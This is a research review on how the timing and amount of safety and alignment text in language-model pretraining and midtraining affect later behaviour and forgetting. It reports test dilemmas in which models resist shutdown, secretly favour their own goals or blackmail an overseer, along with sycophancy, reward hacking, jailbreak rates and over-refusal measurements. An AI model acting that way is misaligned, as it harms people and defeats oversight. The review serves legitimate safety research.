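Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. They reused safety material from Maini, Goyal and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* (2025). A language model had rewritten harmful web pages to keep the facts but explain why acting on them would be risky. It had turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which someone asks for something dangerous and the assistant declines, briefly explains why and sometimes suggests a safer alternative.

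The team also trained some of the models with a warning tag, a special token that marks a document as potentially unsafe. They inserted the tag at random into harmful documents, with a 5% chance at each position, so these models learned to predict it when a text was harmful.

The safety text entered training at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Before then, the model trained only on documents rated safe. The model that never received the safety text therefore trained only on filtered data, with very little about harm of any kind.

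The researchers then gave each model the same instruction tuning, which included some refusals, followed by one pass of fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. After each stage, they measured attack success, the share of harmful prompts that the model complied with.

They generated the answers in two ways. With ordinary decoding, the model draws each token from the ten most likely options. SafeBeam instead develops ten possible continuations at once and discards the half with the highest predicted probability of a warning tag coming next. It can therefore use what a model has learned about harm even if that knowledge has little effect on the answers the model gives with ordinary decoding.

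The table shows which starting points gave the lowest attack success:

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 0% or 20% | 0% |
| Attack strings optimised against each model | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The filtered model was the least safe straight after pretraining. Removing harmful text had not taught it to avoid producing any.

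Sam and colleagues conclude that earlier is generally better. Most of the SafeBeam results fit that conclusion, but with ordinary decoding, starting at 0% of pretraining was never clearly the best. They suggest that a model may benefit from training on ordinary, safe text before harmful text with commentary. This resembles an easy-to-hard order, which did no visible damage here.

The models that started seeing safety text at 0%, 20% and 60% of pretraining all spent the last 40% on the same mixture, so recency can't easily explain the differences between them. Unless those differences are due to chance, they must come from the first 60%. Chance is hard to rule out because pretraining one model took 32 GPUs about a week, and the error bands for ordinary decoding seem to reflect repeated sampling from the same model, not repeated pretraining.

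Fine-tuning on mathematics had the clearest effect. Before it, the model first given safety text 60% of the way through pretraining was among the safest under ordinary decoding. Afterwards, models given safety text earlier were safer, and the one that started at 20% was the safest. Safety behaviour learned late may be lost sooner, but the 60% model was also trained on less safety text.

### Over-refusal and the model's internal activity

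Under ordinary decoding, the models that received safety material starting 0% or 20% of the way through pretraining refused everyday instructions from Alpaca slightly less often than the others. With SafeBeam, earlier starts led to slightly more refusals, but the models' answers were more helpful when they did not refuse. These results don't show how the models would respond to the balloon question.

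The team also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell safe web documents from harmful ones using only the activity in a model's last layer. Introducing safety text earlier made the two kinds of document slightly easier to separate without tags, and the effect was larger with tags. Among the models trained with tags, separation was best when the safety text started at 0% of pretraining. This may be why SafeBeam worked best with the models that had seen tags from the beginning.

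Predicting the tag requires the model to make much the same distinction as the probe, and the model with the 0% start had the most practice, which makes the probe result less surprising. Better separation also doesn't show that a model has learned the intended rule. Harmful and safe web pages tend to differ in topic and vocabulary, so a probe could succeed by detecting alarming words. Lu and colleagues' experiment involved a much finer distinction, between harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

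### Why timing and amount are hard to separate

Suppose pretraining lasts for T tokens, the safety text begins at token s, and from then on it makes up a share d of everything the model reads. The total amount of safety text is then

A = d(T − s)

Starting safety text later in pretraining must reduce its total amount, increase its share of the data from that point on, or both. If the share stays the same, a start at 60% gives a model only 40% as much safety text as a start at 0%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't equalise the amounts. They could have done so by making the share two and a half times as large in the run that started at 60%, but then the larger share could have explained the result.

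This weakens some of the findings more than others. The advantage of starting at 0% with SafeBeam could come entirely from seeing more tags, and so could the advantage of earlier starts after the mathematics fine-tuning. But with ordinary decoding, the models that started at 20% or 60% were safer after pretraining even though they had read less safety text. Reading less of it can't have made them safer unless a large amount does harm, so this result is better evidence that timing has an effect.

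Swapping two fixed blocks of text, as in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, keeps the amount and density the same, but it also moves the ordinary text, so the models end pretraining on different material.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied a different kind of safety text. The web contains many novels about hostile machines and articles about AI systems that deceive people. A model may learn from these how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which studies the same question, calls this self-fulfilling misalignment.

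The team pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. To measure misalignment, they had a language model write 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned option always has some practical appeal, such as gaining more resources or avoiding a shutdown.

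For 2,671 of these questions, other language models wrote thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. In one set, the AI makes the aligned choice and the text explains why it avoided the alternative, while in another it makes the misaligned choice.

Tice and colleagues added these documents at different points:

- Throughout training, at about 1% of the text in both pretraining and midtraining, or roughly 5.5 billion tokens in all.
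- In midtraining only, again at about 1%, which comes to 0.5 billion tokens.
- In a short last stage of 1 billion tokens, of which half were synthetic documents and half were repeated from midtraining.

When the documents about well-behaved AI appeared throughout training, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. On the 1,503 questions for which nobody had written documents, they fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped less, lowering the 45% only to 31%.

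The next table compares the placements. It gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the questions that had matching documents, before and after post-training (supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO):

| Added documents | Placement | Synthetic tokens (billions) | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 5.5 | 9.2 | 13.2 |
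| Well-behaved AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Well-behaved AI | Last stage only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| Misbehaving AI | Throughout | 5.5 | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Misbehaving AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Misbehaving AI | Last stage only | 0.5 | 73.5 | 45.7 |

Before post-training, later documents had larger effects in both directions. This looks like a recency effect, and the learning rate probably contributed. The rate was 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ at the end of pretraining, but it rose again to a peak of 2.25 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 19 times higher, in both midtraining and the last stage. The late documents therefore changed the weights much more than they would have at the end of an ordinary learning-rate decay.

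### After post-training

Most of the advantage of adding good examples late disappeared after post-training. The rate of misaligned choices rose by about 14 percentage points in the model trained on good examples in a final stage, but by only 4 points in the model trained on them throughout. The two models ended with similar rates, 15.2% and 13.2% respectively, although the first was trained on about a tenth as much synthetic text.

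The remaining gap of two points is too small to rank the models. When the prompt told them that they were helpful, honest and harmless, their rates were 9.4% and 9.3%. In a version of the experiment that also removed natural discussion of AI, the last-stage model did better than the other without that prompt (11.9% against 15.6%) but worse with it.

Surprisingly, post-training made these models worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the post-training examples and the questions. The examples mostly taught the models to refuse dangerous requests from users, while the questions are about what an AI would do with its own opportunities to deceive or gain power.

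The midtraining-only model is the more informative comparison because it had the same midtraining mixture as the model with documents throughout, so the main difference between them is the 5 billion synthetic tokens in pretraining. Before post-training, the model trained on those extra documents scored slightly worse (9.2% against 6.0%). After post-training, it scored much better (13.2% against 24.2%). The early documents seem to have made the behaviour more durable without improving the score beforehand. Bruijns and colleagues saw something similar with their artificial language.

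Those 5 billion tokens were extra, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The amount of synthetic text can't fully explain the results either, because the midtraining-only and last-stage models trained on the same number of synthetic tokens and still ended nine points apart. The last stage came later and was about 50 times as dense in synthetic text, and either difference could explain the gap. No model trained on the documents only early in pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether the effect of early examples would last without later ones.

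### A better result from bad examples

The strangest result in the table is for the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI throughout training. After post-training, it made the misaligned choice 26.9% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the model with no added documents. This eight-point gap is well outside the variation between prompts, and it was about as large or larger with each system prompt tested.

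Tice and colleagues tentatively suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour helps a model represent that behaviour clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. They point to earlier research in which toxic pretraining text had this effect. The idea also fits the poor performance of Sam and colleagues' filtered model, which had no chance to learn what harm looks like.

But the model's misalignment rate had already dropped substantially before post-training began, in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of documents about misbehaving AI stayed the same. The researchers found no obvious fault in their set-up to explain this. Midtraining was also the first stage to deliberately include multiple-choice questions, so a change in how the model handled that format may have contributed.

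The same documents had the opposite effect when they came late. Models that saw bad examples only in midtraining or the last stage ended up about ten points worse than the baseline. This could mean that bad examples help only when they come early enough for the model to learn from them before the later stages. It could also mean that they help only in large numbers, since the run with bad examples throughout had eleven times as many.

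### What the two-choice questions can show

Each model needed about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the team trained only one per condition. They estimated error by asking every question in eight formats, with the options in both orders. This guards against a model's tendency to pick the answer marked A, but a second training run might still have given different results.

If the aligned option usually sounds more open and more deferential to the developers, a model could also pick it by tone, without weighing the situation. The held-out questions don't rule this out, because they have the same format and cover similar subjects. Testing for it would require harder questions, such as ones in which the deferential option is the harmful one.

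Other tests suggest a fairly narrow effect. The documents hardly changed the models' scores on broad personality traits such as openness and agreeableness. Fictional stories about kind AI companions, tested as a separate midtraining mix, had far less effect than the documents written around the test questions. The good examples also did not reliably protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to give bad advice in one area starts giving harmful answers in others. All four main models developed it after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

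The models' misalignment rates stayed near their post-training levels after further training on about 730 million tokens of harmless data (Python and multiple-choice questions).

### Where the two experiments agree

Both experiments suggest that showing a model how to respond to harm works better than keeping harm out of its training text. Both also show that late material can look more effective in a test straight after pretraining than it does after further training. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, the model that started safety text 60% of the way through pretraining was no longer among the safest after the mathematics fine-tuning. Much of the effect of Tice and colleagues' last stage disappeared in post-training.

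The two teams disagree about timing mostly because they define "late" differently. Sam and colleagues' latest start still left 240 billion tokens of training with safety material, whereas Tice and colleagues use "late" to mean the last 50 billion tokens or the last 1 billion. A developer could follow both findings by introducing safety material a fifth of the way through training and increasing its concentration at the end, though neither team tried this.

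Sam and colleagues measured whether a model produces harmful text on request, while Tice and colleagues measured which action a model picks for an AI in a dilemma. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Neither team tested its models on harmless requests that look dangerous.

### The same sentences from the start or only at the end

A later experiment, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), deals with the amount directly. It inserted short comments into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token training set. Half of the commented text came from documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful, and half from a random sample of harmless ones. Each comment is a first-person reflection on the text so far, written by a language model to fit a constitution of 35 principles for how an AI should behave. The same special marker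 introduces each reflection and, later in fine-tuning, the assistant's answers.

One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on documents that included the reflections throughout pretraining. A second was trained on the same documents without the reflections, then on all of the reflections in a final stage. The training loss in that stage covered only the reflections, so both models learned from the same tokens overall. A third was trained on the reflections both throughout pretraining and in the final stage. All three then received the same supervised fine-tuning.

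The results depended on what the researchers measured:

- **Moral dilemmas:** the early model chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late one. The late model did no better than a model without reflections.
- **Following the constitution:** on the harder questions, the early model was ahead by about 14 points.
- **Resisting jailbreaks** (prompts designed to trick a model into complying with harmful requests): the late model did as well or slightly better, and both beat the model without reflections.

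So recent exposure seems to be enough for refusals, but models chose better in unfamiliar dilemmas when they saw the safety text early. In smaller models, with 1.7 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens, the early model led by only about 4 points on the dilemmas and 7 on the constitution. If the lead does grow with scale, small experiments will tend to understate the value of starting early. But this trend rests on two model sizes, and the larger models also trained on five times as much text.

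The runs used the same amount of reflection text but differed in its density, the number of training steps and the learning rate. By the formula above, fitting the same text into a later stage makes it denser, and here the reflections went from about half a percent of the training text to all of the text that counted towards the loss. The final stage replaced the usual last tenth of pretraining and took 72,895 steps instead of about 25,000, because each document had a sequence to itself. The learning rate fell steadily to zero over that stage, so it averaged about half its peak for the late reflections, compared with about 95% of the peak for the early ones.

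The model trained twice on the reflections went through the same unusual final stage as the late model and still did well on the dilemmas and the constitution, so that stage doesn't seem to damage a model's values. It may only have been a poor way to teach them, and a higher learning rate might have worked better.

The early advantage also depended on the fine-tuning that followed. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary answers instead of answers in the same voice as the reflections, much of the benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews other attempts to teach written principles in midtraining and reports mixed success after post-training.

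On the dilemmas, this is hard to reconcile with Tice and colleagues' result that half a billion tokens in the last stage did almost as well as eleven times as many spread over the whole run. The discrepancy may come from how closely the training text resembles the test. Tice and colleagues' documents describe an AI facing much the same choices as the test questions, and even the held-out questions deal with familiar themes such as deception and power. The reflections comment on ordinary web pages and never mention the dilemmas, so a model has to apply their principles to a new kind of situation. Late training may be enough to teach a model what an AI does in a particular situation, but less effective at teaching principles that it applies elsewhere.

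## Whether early or late learning lasts when training moves on

Minder and colleagues found that late reflections protected a model against jailbreaks as well as early ones did. Their tests cannot show which model would stay safe if a company then fine-tuned both on its own documents. To find out how long a behaviour lasts, researchers have to train the model further and test it again.

### How networks forget

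Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during later training, happens because each update lowers the error only on the current batch. If the batch contains no refusals, the gradient includes no term that preserves refusal behavior, and training on the new task can change any weight that refusal also uses.

Two models that behave alike can therefore forget at different rates. In the two-weight example, one model handles the easy refusal cases with weights of (0.3, 0.1), mostly through the shortcut. Another handles them with (0, 1), through the intended rule. Both give exactly 1 on those cases, so a test on them would show no difference. Suppose both then train on harmless requests that contain alarming words. As described earlier, the first loses the shortcut and then hardly refuses anything. The second makes no errors on the new data, so it doesn't change.

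The standard remedy is replay, which mixes earlier data into later training. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) gives the loss when a share p of the training data is replayed:

(1 − p) × (loss on new data) + p × (loss on earlier data)

Forgetting now raises the training loss, so the gradient works against it.

### Target data mixed into pretraining

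Replay acts during the later stage, whereas Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer can make a skill more durable before that stage begins, in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of mostly web text, and models with 1 billion weights on about 20 billion. They then trained each model on a target set, either FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers, or writing about music. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 200 million tokens of different data, such as chemistry text, and measured how well it still predicted unseen target text.

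In one comparison, the team varied how much of the music text they mixed into pretraining, from none to all of it, then trained every model on the full music set until it stopped improving. The models then predicted music text about equally well. After the chemistry stage, those that had more music text in pretraining had forgotten less of it.

The models that saw music during pretraining had also seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a version in which every model saw each music text exactly once, either during pretraining or in the later music stage. Moving texts into pretraining made the models worse at music before the chemistry stage but better after it. This is fairly direct evidence that order affects retention, since the examples and their number stayed the same.

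The paper says the best split is between the two extremes. But it also says retention improves consistently as more text moves into pretraining, which would favour moving all of it. An intermediate split makes more sense as a compromise for a developer who cares about performance at both points.

The learning rate may explain part of the benefit. In the 1-billion-weight models, it peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining, compared with at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the target stage. But early mixing also did better when the team tried a range of target-stage rates and compared the best trade-offs, so the learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

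In the smaller models, early mixing improved the trade-off between keeping the old skill and learning the new one in all four data combinations the team tried. In the larger models, it helped with Tulu 3, a newer instruction collection that includes some safety examples, but made no noticeable difference with FLAN. *Mix Early, Forget Less* reports the same benefit when the target data makes up a few per cent of pretraining, but it adds little independent support because its experiments and conclusions are so similar to those of Feng and colleagues.

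Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple linear network, in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other, so if both are zero, they stay at zero. A model pretrained without music has no features specific to it, so post-training can only adjust features that web text also uses, and the next round of fine-tuning changes them again. With some music in pretraining, the model forms separate features that chemistry text doesn't activate, so chemistry training doesn't change them. Real networks start with small random weights instead of zeros, so the contrast should be less sharp.

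The same mechanism could preserve a bad habit, as when hard cases without alarming words left the shortcut weight unchanged in the two-weight example.

The team also examined OLMo 2 7B, an existing model whose pretraining they could not change. They fine-tuned it on chemistry and measured how much it forgot of 50,000 instruction examples from its earlier fine-tuning. It forgot less of the examples that the base model had predicted well. This gap was roughly fourfold even among examples that the model had predicted equally well just before the chemistry training. But the familiar examples may be easier, and easy material may be harder to forget regardless of when a model learns it.

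### Replay and early target data

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also help a model learn the new task. They trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens, including 4 million from a target set. They searched for the best schedule, first with all the target data in the last stage and then with some of it allowed earlier.

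The table shows how many times more target data the ordinary schedule, which puts all of it at the end without replay, would need to match each result:

| Target data | Replay, all target data last | Best schedule, with early target data allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instructions | 2.06 | 4.80 |

Introducing some of the target data early helped with mathematics and instructions but not with code. When three quarters of it came early, replay stopped helping. These results were measured at the end of training, so they do not show what would survive another stage. The learning rate had a much larger effect than either early data or replay. For mathematics, keeping the rate high until the last tenth of training, instead of lowering it throughout, helped as much as having 28 times the target data.

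Models that see data early often also see more of it. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), the company DatologyAI mixed specialised text into pretraining, then fine-tuned on the same text. The models learned the specialised material better and forgot less general knowledge. But when that text made up 5% of pretraining, the model went through it about 33 times before fine-tuning began. When the collection of specialised text was small, introducing it later in pretraining worked better.

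### Safety behaviour after further training

Most of this evidence concerns predicting text about music, chemistry or mathematics. Minder and colleagues ran a similar test on values and refusals by training their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. Scores on the constitution and the moral dilemmas fell for every model, but the models with early reflections still scored higher than the others.

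Early exposure gave a lasting advantage in values, but refusals were less durable. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training (replay) kept the rate at about 2% for every model.

In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), models learned to comment on the safety of their own answers, either in post-training alone or in both pretraining and post-training. Both kept this habit after harmless fine-tuning. Under fine-tuning intended to break their safety, the habit disappeared quickly in the model that had learned it only in post-training and lasted longer in the model that had learned it in both stages. The model trained in both stages also had more practice, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

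Late training can produce durable behaviour too. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded beneficial traits. The researchers then trained both versions to give bad medical advice. Scores on three broader alignment tests fell by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27 for the version without reinforcement learning, but by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16 for the version with it.

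*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's predictions. Only the teacher had learned safety in pretraining. After distillation, the student kept more of its safety during mathematics fine-tuning than a copy that had received only ordinary safety training. At least some of the durability from safety pretraining can therefore be added later.

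How much a model forgets also depends on what it learns next. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), models learned compassion for animals in midtraining. Fine-tuning them on general helpfulness lowered their compassion scores below those of a base model without the compassion training. Fine-tuning on code lowered the scores less, leaving them not significantly different from the base model's, but this result doesn't show that the added compassion survived.

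### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that pretraining has a lasting effect on a model. They use "elasticity" for a model's tendency to return towards its pretrained behaviour. Elasticity has two parts. Resistance means that aligning a model is harder than undoing the alignment, and rebound means that a more strongly aligned model loses its alignment faster when it is then trained in the opposite direction.

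To test resistance, the team saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier versions on later answers and later versions on earlier answers. Training on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier answers were easier to predict, so this is indirect evidence of resistance.

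To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training began with better scores, but their scores worsened faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. A similar experiment with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern.

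Their theory relates forgetting to the size of each dataset. After a small amount of new training, the change in how well a model fits an earlier dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

change in fit ∝ 1 / (size of the dataset)

By this rule, a dataset a thousand times larger loses a thousandth as much. Pretraining data is far larger than alignment data, so the model should lose far more of its alignment than of its pretraining. But the derivation treats all the data as one combined set and ignores the order in which the model saw it. Pretraining would have the same advantage if it came last. Elasticity is therefore a claim about the quantity of data, and it doesn't support the idea that a few early alignment examples have special influence.

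### Rebound and traces of earlier training

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for rebound from the training updates. In the simplest case, each answer is a single token and training on one token does not directly affect the scores of others. If S is the probability of an aligned answer, one update changes it by about

ηS(1 − S) × [p·a − p·u − S‖a‖² + (1 − S)‖u‖²]

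Here η is the learning rate, and p gives the probabilities of answers in the new training data. The distributions a and u give the model's probabilities among aligned answers and among unaligned answers, and each adds up to 1. The terms p·a and p·u measure how much the new data overlaps with each kind of answer. Huang and colleagues call the difference between these two terms the driving force.

The other two terms make up the rebound force. ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities in a, so it measures how narrow the aligned answers are. It is 1 if the model has a single stock refusal and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten. If S is 0.9 and the unaligned answers are spread equally over ten options, the rebound force is −0.89 with one stock refusal and −0.08 with ten equally likely refusals, about eleven times weaker.

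Huang and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B lose safety faster when they learn narrower refusals. They taught the models to refuse with one of four sets of answers: a single fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, individual answers from another model, or those answers rewritten in ten styles. They then trained the models on either unsafe answers or ordinary instructions. Models with narrower refusals lost safety faster, even when compared at the same level of safety. The learning rate was constant and identical in both stages, so it cannot explain the difference.

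The crudest refusals were the easiest to remove, which counts against one version of the worry about easy cases. But the experiment varied the answers and kept the requests the same, so it doesn't show whether narrow rules about when to refuse are as easy to remove.

The formula has no term for pretraining. Rebound also occurs in the other direction. Models trained on harmful advice returned to normal after a few steps of training on good advice.

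That return was incomplete. The team trained models on safe answers, reversed the training until the safety score was back where it started, then trained on safe answers again. Models with a longer first round relearned faster. Even with the score back at its starting level, Gemma models gave the tokens of the safe answers more probability than before any safety training. On a geometric average, the increase was about 26% for models with 128 steps of earlier safety training and about 40% for those with 1,024. Training on harmful advice showed the same pattern, so a model that has apparently recovered from bad training may need only a little more of it to misbehave again.

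### Later training that strengthens a tendency

Later training does not always weaken what a model learned earlier. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to be consistent across different samples or wordings of a request. These methods usually need no human labels because the model's own answers or internal activity serve as the target.

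Africa and Mani first gave models of 7 to 70 billion weights one of four faults. To make a model sycophantic, they trained it on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed an answer and the model confirmed it. The user was always right, so every example was an easy case in which agreeing with the user and checking the arithmetic led to the same reply. The resulting models also confirmed wrong answers. The researchers then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The last column gives the average change for one of them, which trains the model to have similar internal activity on both prompts in a pair.

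| Fault | Runs in which it became less common | Average change with activity matching, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 |
| Shortcut in rating restaurant reviews | 50% | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 |

Sycophancy usually grew stronger, while reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually weakened. The restaurant shortcut, which linked words such as "ambiance" to particular ratings, showed no consistent change. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces faults that stay stable when the prompt or sampling method changes. Sycophantic answers followed much the same template each time, while reward hacking varied widely.

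Training models on their own most likely answers left sycophancy almost unchanged, at −0.7 points on average. Asking a model to revise its answers before training on them raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. The extra training alone was therefore not enough to increase sycophancy.

This differs from entrenchment, in which a shortcut persists despite correction, because these models never received independent corrections. Earlier training did affect the outcome. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but had almost no effect in the versions Meta had already trained as assistants.

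## Principles first, examples second

Africa and Mani's arithmetic examples could not show a model whether to agree with the user or to check the sum. Some researchers therefore propose training a model first on documents that state a rule and give the reasons for it, and then on examples of the rule in use. If this works, a model can learn the intended rule even from easy cases. Before seeing examples of refusals, for instance, it might train on memos and articles explaining that an assistant refuses a request because of the harm it would do, however the request is worded.

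This is usually called alignment midtraining. The documents look like ordinary text, and the model learns to predict them as it would a web page. The model then trains on example answers, often followed by reinforcement learning. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) follows this sequence, and in the last stage another model grades answers against a written constitution.

### Anthropic's constitution documents

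*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses this approach for its Claude models. The main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it can act on its own. In one, the model faces a shutdown and discovers that the person in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. They then trained it on a small set of general conversations. The documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. In a smaller model, the advantage also persisted through reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction as the documents. The researchers do not claim that their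 methods would protect a model from training that rewards cheating.

Reasons also helped when they were part of the examples. The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas. This lowered its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three scenarios. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. So explanations don't have to come before the examples to help. Kutasov and colleagues didn't train any model on examples first and documents second, so their results don't show how much of the benefit depends on the order.

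### Documents that change what examples teach

The proposal claims that the same examples teach a model different lessons depending on which documents it trained on first. This is a stronger claim than that documents improve a model's behaviour, which they might do without affecting what it learns from later examples. Li and colleagues tested the stronger claim in 2026 with a method called Model Spec Midtraining. One set of documents linked a liking for cream cheese to affordability, and another linked it to America. The researchers then trained models on the same examples favouring cream cheese to see whether the models would come to favour affordable things in general or American things.

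In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues repeated this test on six open models. They measured how strongly each model favoured the value in question after four kinds of training, then calculated

(documents and examples) − (examples only) − (documents only) + (neither)

Suppose documents alone raise the score by 10 points, examples alone by 5, and documents followed by examples by 30. The combined gain is 15 points larger than it would be if the two effects simply added up.

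Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The effects were also inconsistent across models. Mistral Nemo had the largest effect for affordability (0.199) but almost none for America (0.010), while Llama had the largest for America (0.160) and none for affordability. The team ran each condition once and lacked some of the original data and scoring code.

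Li and colleagues' results on harmful behaviour are stronger. In a test like Anthropic's, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 68% of the time before alignment training, 48% after training on examples alone, and 5% after training on documents and then examples. Baines and colleagues tested the released models and got 67%, 48% and 3%.

Documents can also teach a model to treat bad examples as exceptions. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a marker for a special mode and wrote documents about AI systems that misbehave in this mode but act normally outside it. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on the documents, then on harmful advice with the marker in every prompt. When prompts lacked the marker, the model gave misaligned answers to similar questions 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained on the same advice and prompts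 but not the documents. The model trained on the documents still picked up harmless features of the examples, such as answering in German.

This is fairly direct evidence that earlier documents can change what a model learns from examples. But the result did not hold reliably for models with 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family. An ordinary prompt that described the assistant as deliberately harmful during fine-tuning worked at least as well, without any midtraining.

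The effect of documents can also be short-lived. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to show concern for animals, using either documents or questions with answers. They then trained both versions on unrelated instructions. The table gives scores on a 26-question test, in percent:

| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
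|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The last gap is not statistically significant. The gap shrank because one model lost about 25 points and the other gained about 11. The large initial gap is hard to interpret because the documents supplied about 5.1 million tokens to learn from and the answers only 0.19 million.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that Tice and colleagues' documents had a more lasting effect than their own. They added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started from a base model. They suggest that this difference in order may explain the result, but they did not test it.

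### The ship-dispatch task

Baines and colleagues also designed a task with two possible motives. In a fictional sea-trading world, an AI clerk assigns voyages to crews. The Charter motive is to follow a set of rules unrelated to cost. A crew qualifies if it has enough skill for the voyage, has completed fewer than three voyages that week and has any speciality the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules settle ties. The Coin motive is to maximise profit by picking the crew with the lowest total price.

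In one training example, five crews bid for a voyage of difficulty 4. Only Kest, a crew with a skill of 5, qualifies. Kest is also the cheapest at 405 coins, and the next cheapest crew asks for 510. Kest is therefore the choice whether the motive is to follow the Charter or to make a profit, and the answer includes no reason for choosing it. If that other crew had asked for 300 coins, it would have been the more profitable choice, but the Charter would still have required Kest.

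Each model went through three stages:

1. **Midtraining:** the model trained on Charter documents or Coin documents, mixed half and half with general text. A control model trained only on general text.
2. **Instruction tuning:** the model trained on about 100 million tokens of general instructions with answers.
3. **Task fine-tuning:** the model trained twice on 8,192 dispatch examples.

The team then tested the models on voyages where the two motives lead to different crews. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion weights and trained on 47.5 million tokens of documents repeated four times, for a total of 190 million tokens.

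In the main comparison, the task examples were either all ambiguous, like the one above, or included 164 (2%) that clearly favoured one motive. The table shows what percentage of GLM-4.5-Air's answers chose the Charter's crew and what percentage chose the cheapest crew. The rest named another crew or were unreadable.

| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the Charter |
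|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 Charter, 7 Coin | 13 Charter, 82 Coin | 92 Charter, 5 Coin |
| Neither | 37 Charter, 55 Coin | 5 Charter, 92 Coin | 77 Charter, 9 Coin |
| Coin | 5 Charter, 92 Coin | 0 Charter, 62 Coin | 38 Charter, 46 Coin |

When every example was ambiguous, the documents largely determined which motive the model followed, as proponents of midtraining would predict. But when 164 examples favoured profit, the model trained on Charter documents followed the Charter only 13% of the time, eight points more than the control model, which was trained without Charter documents.

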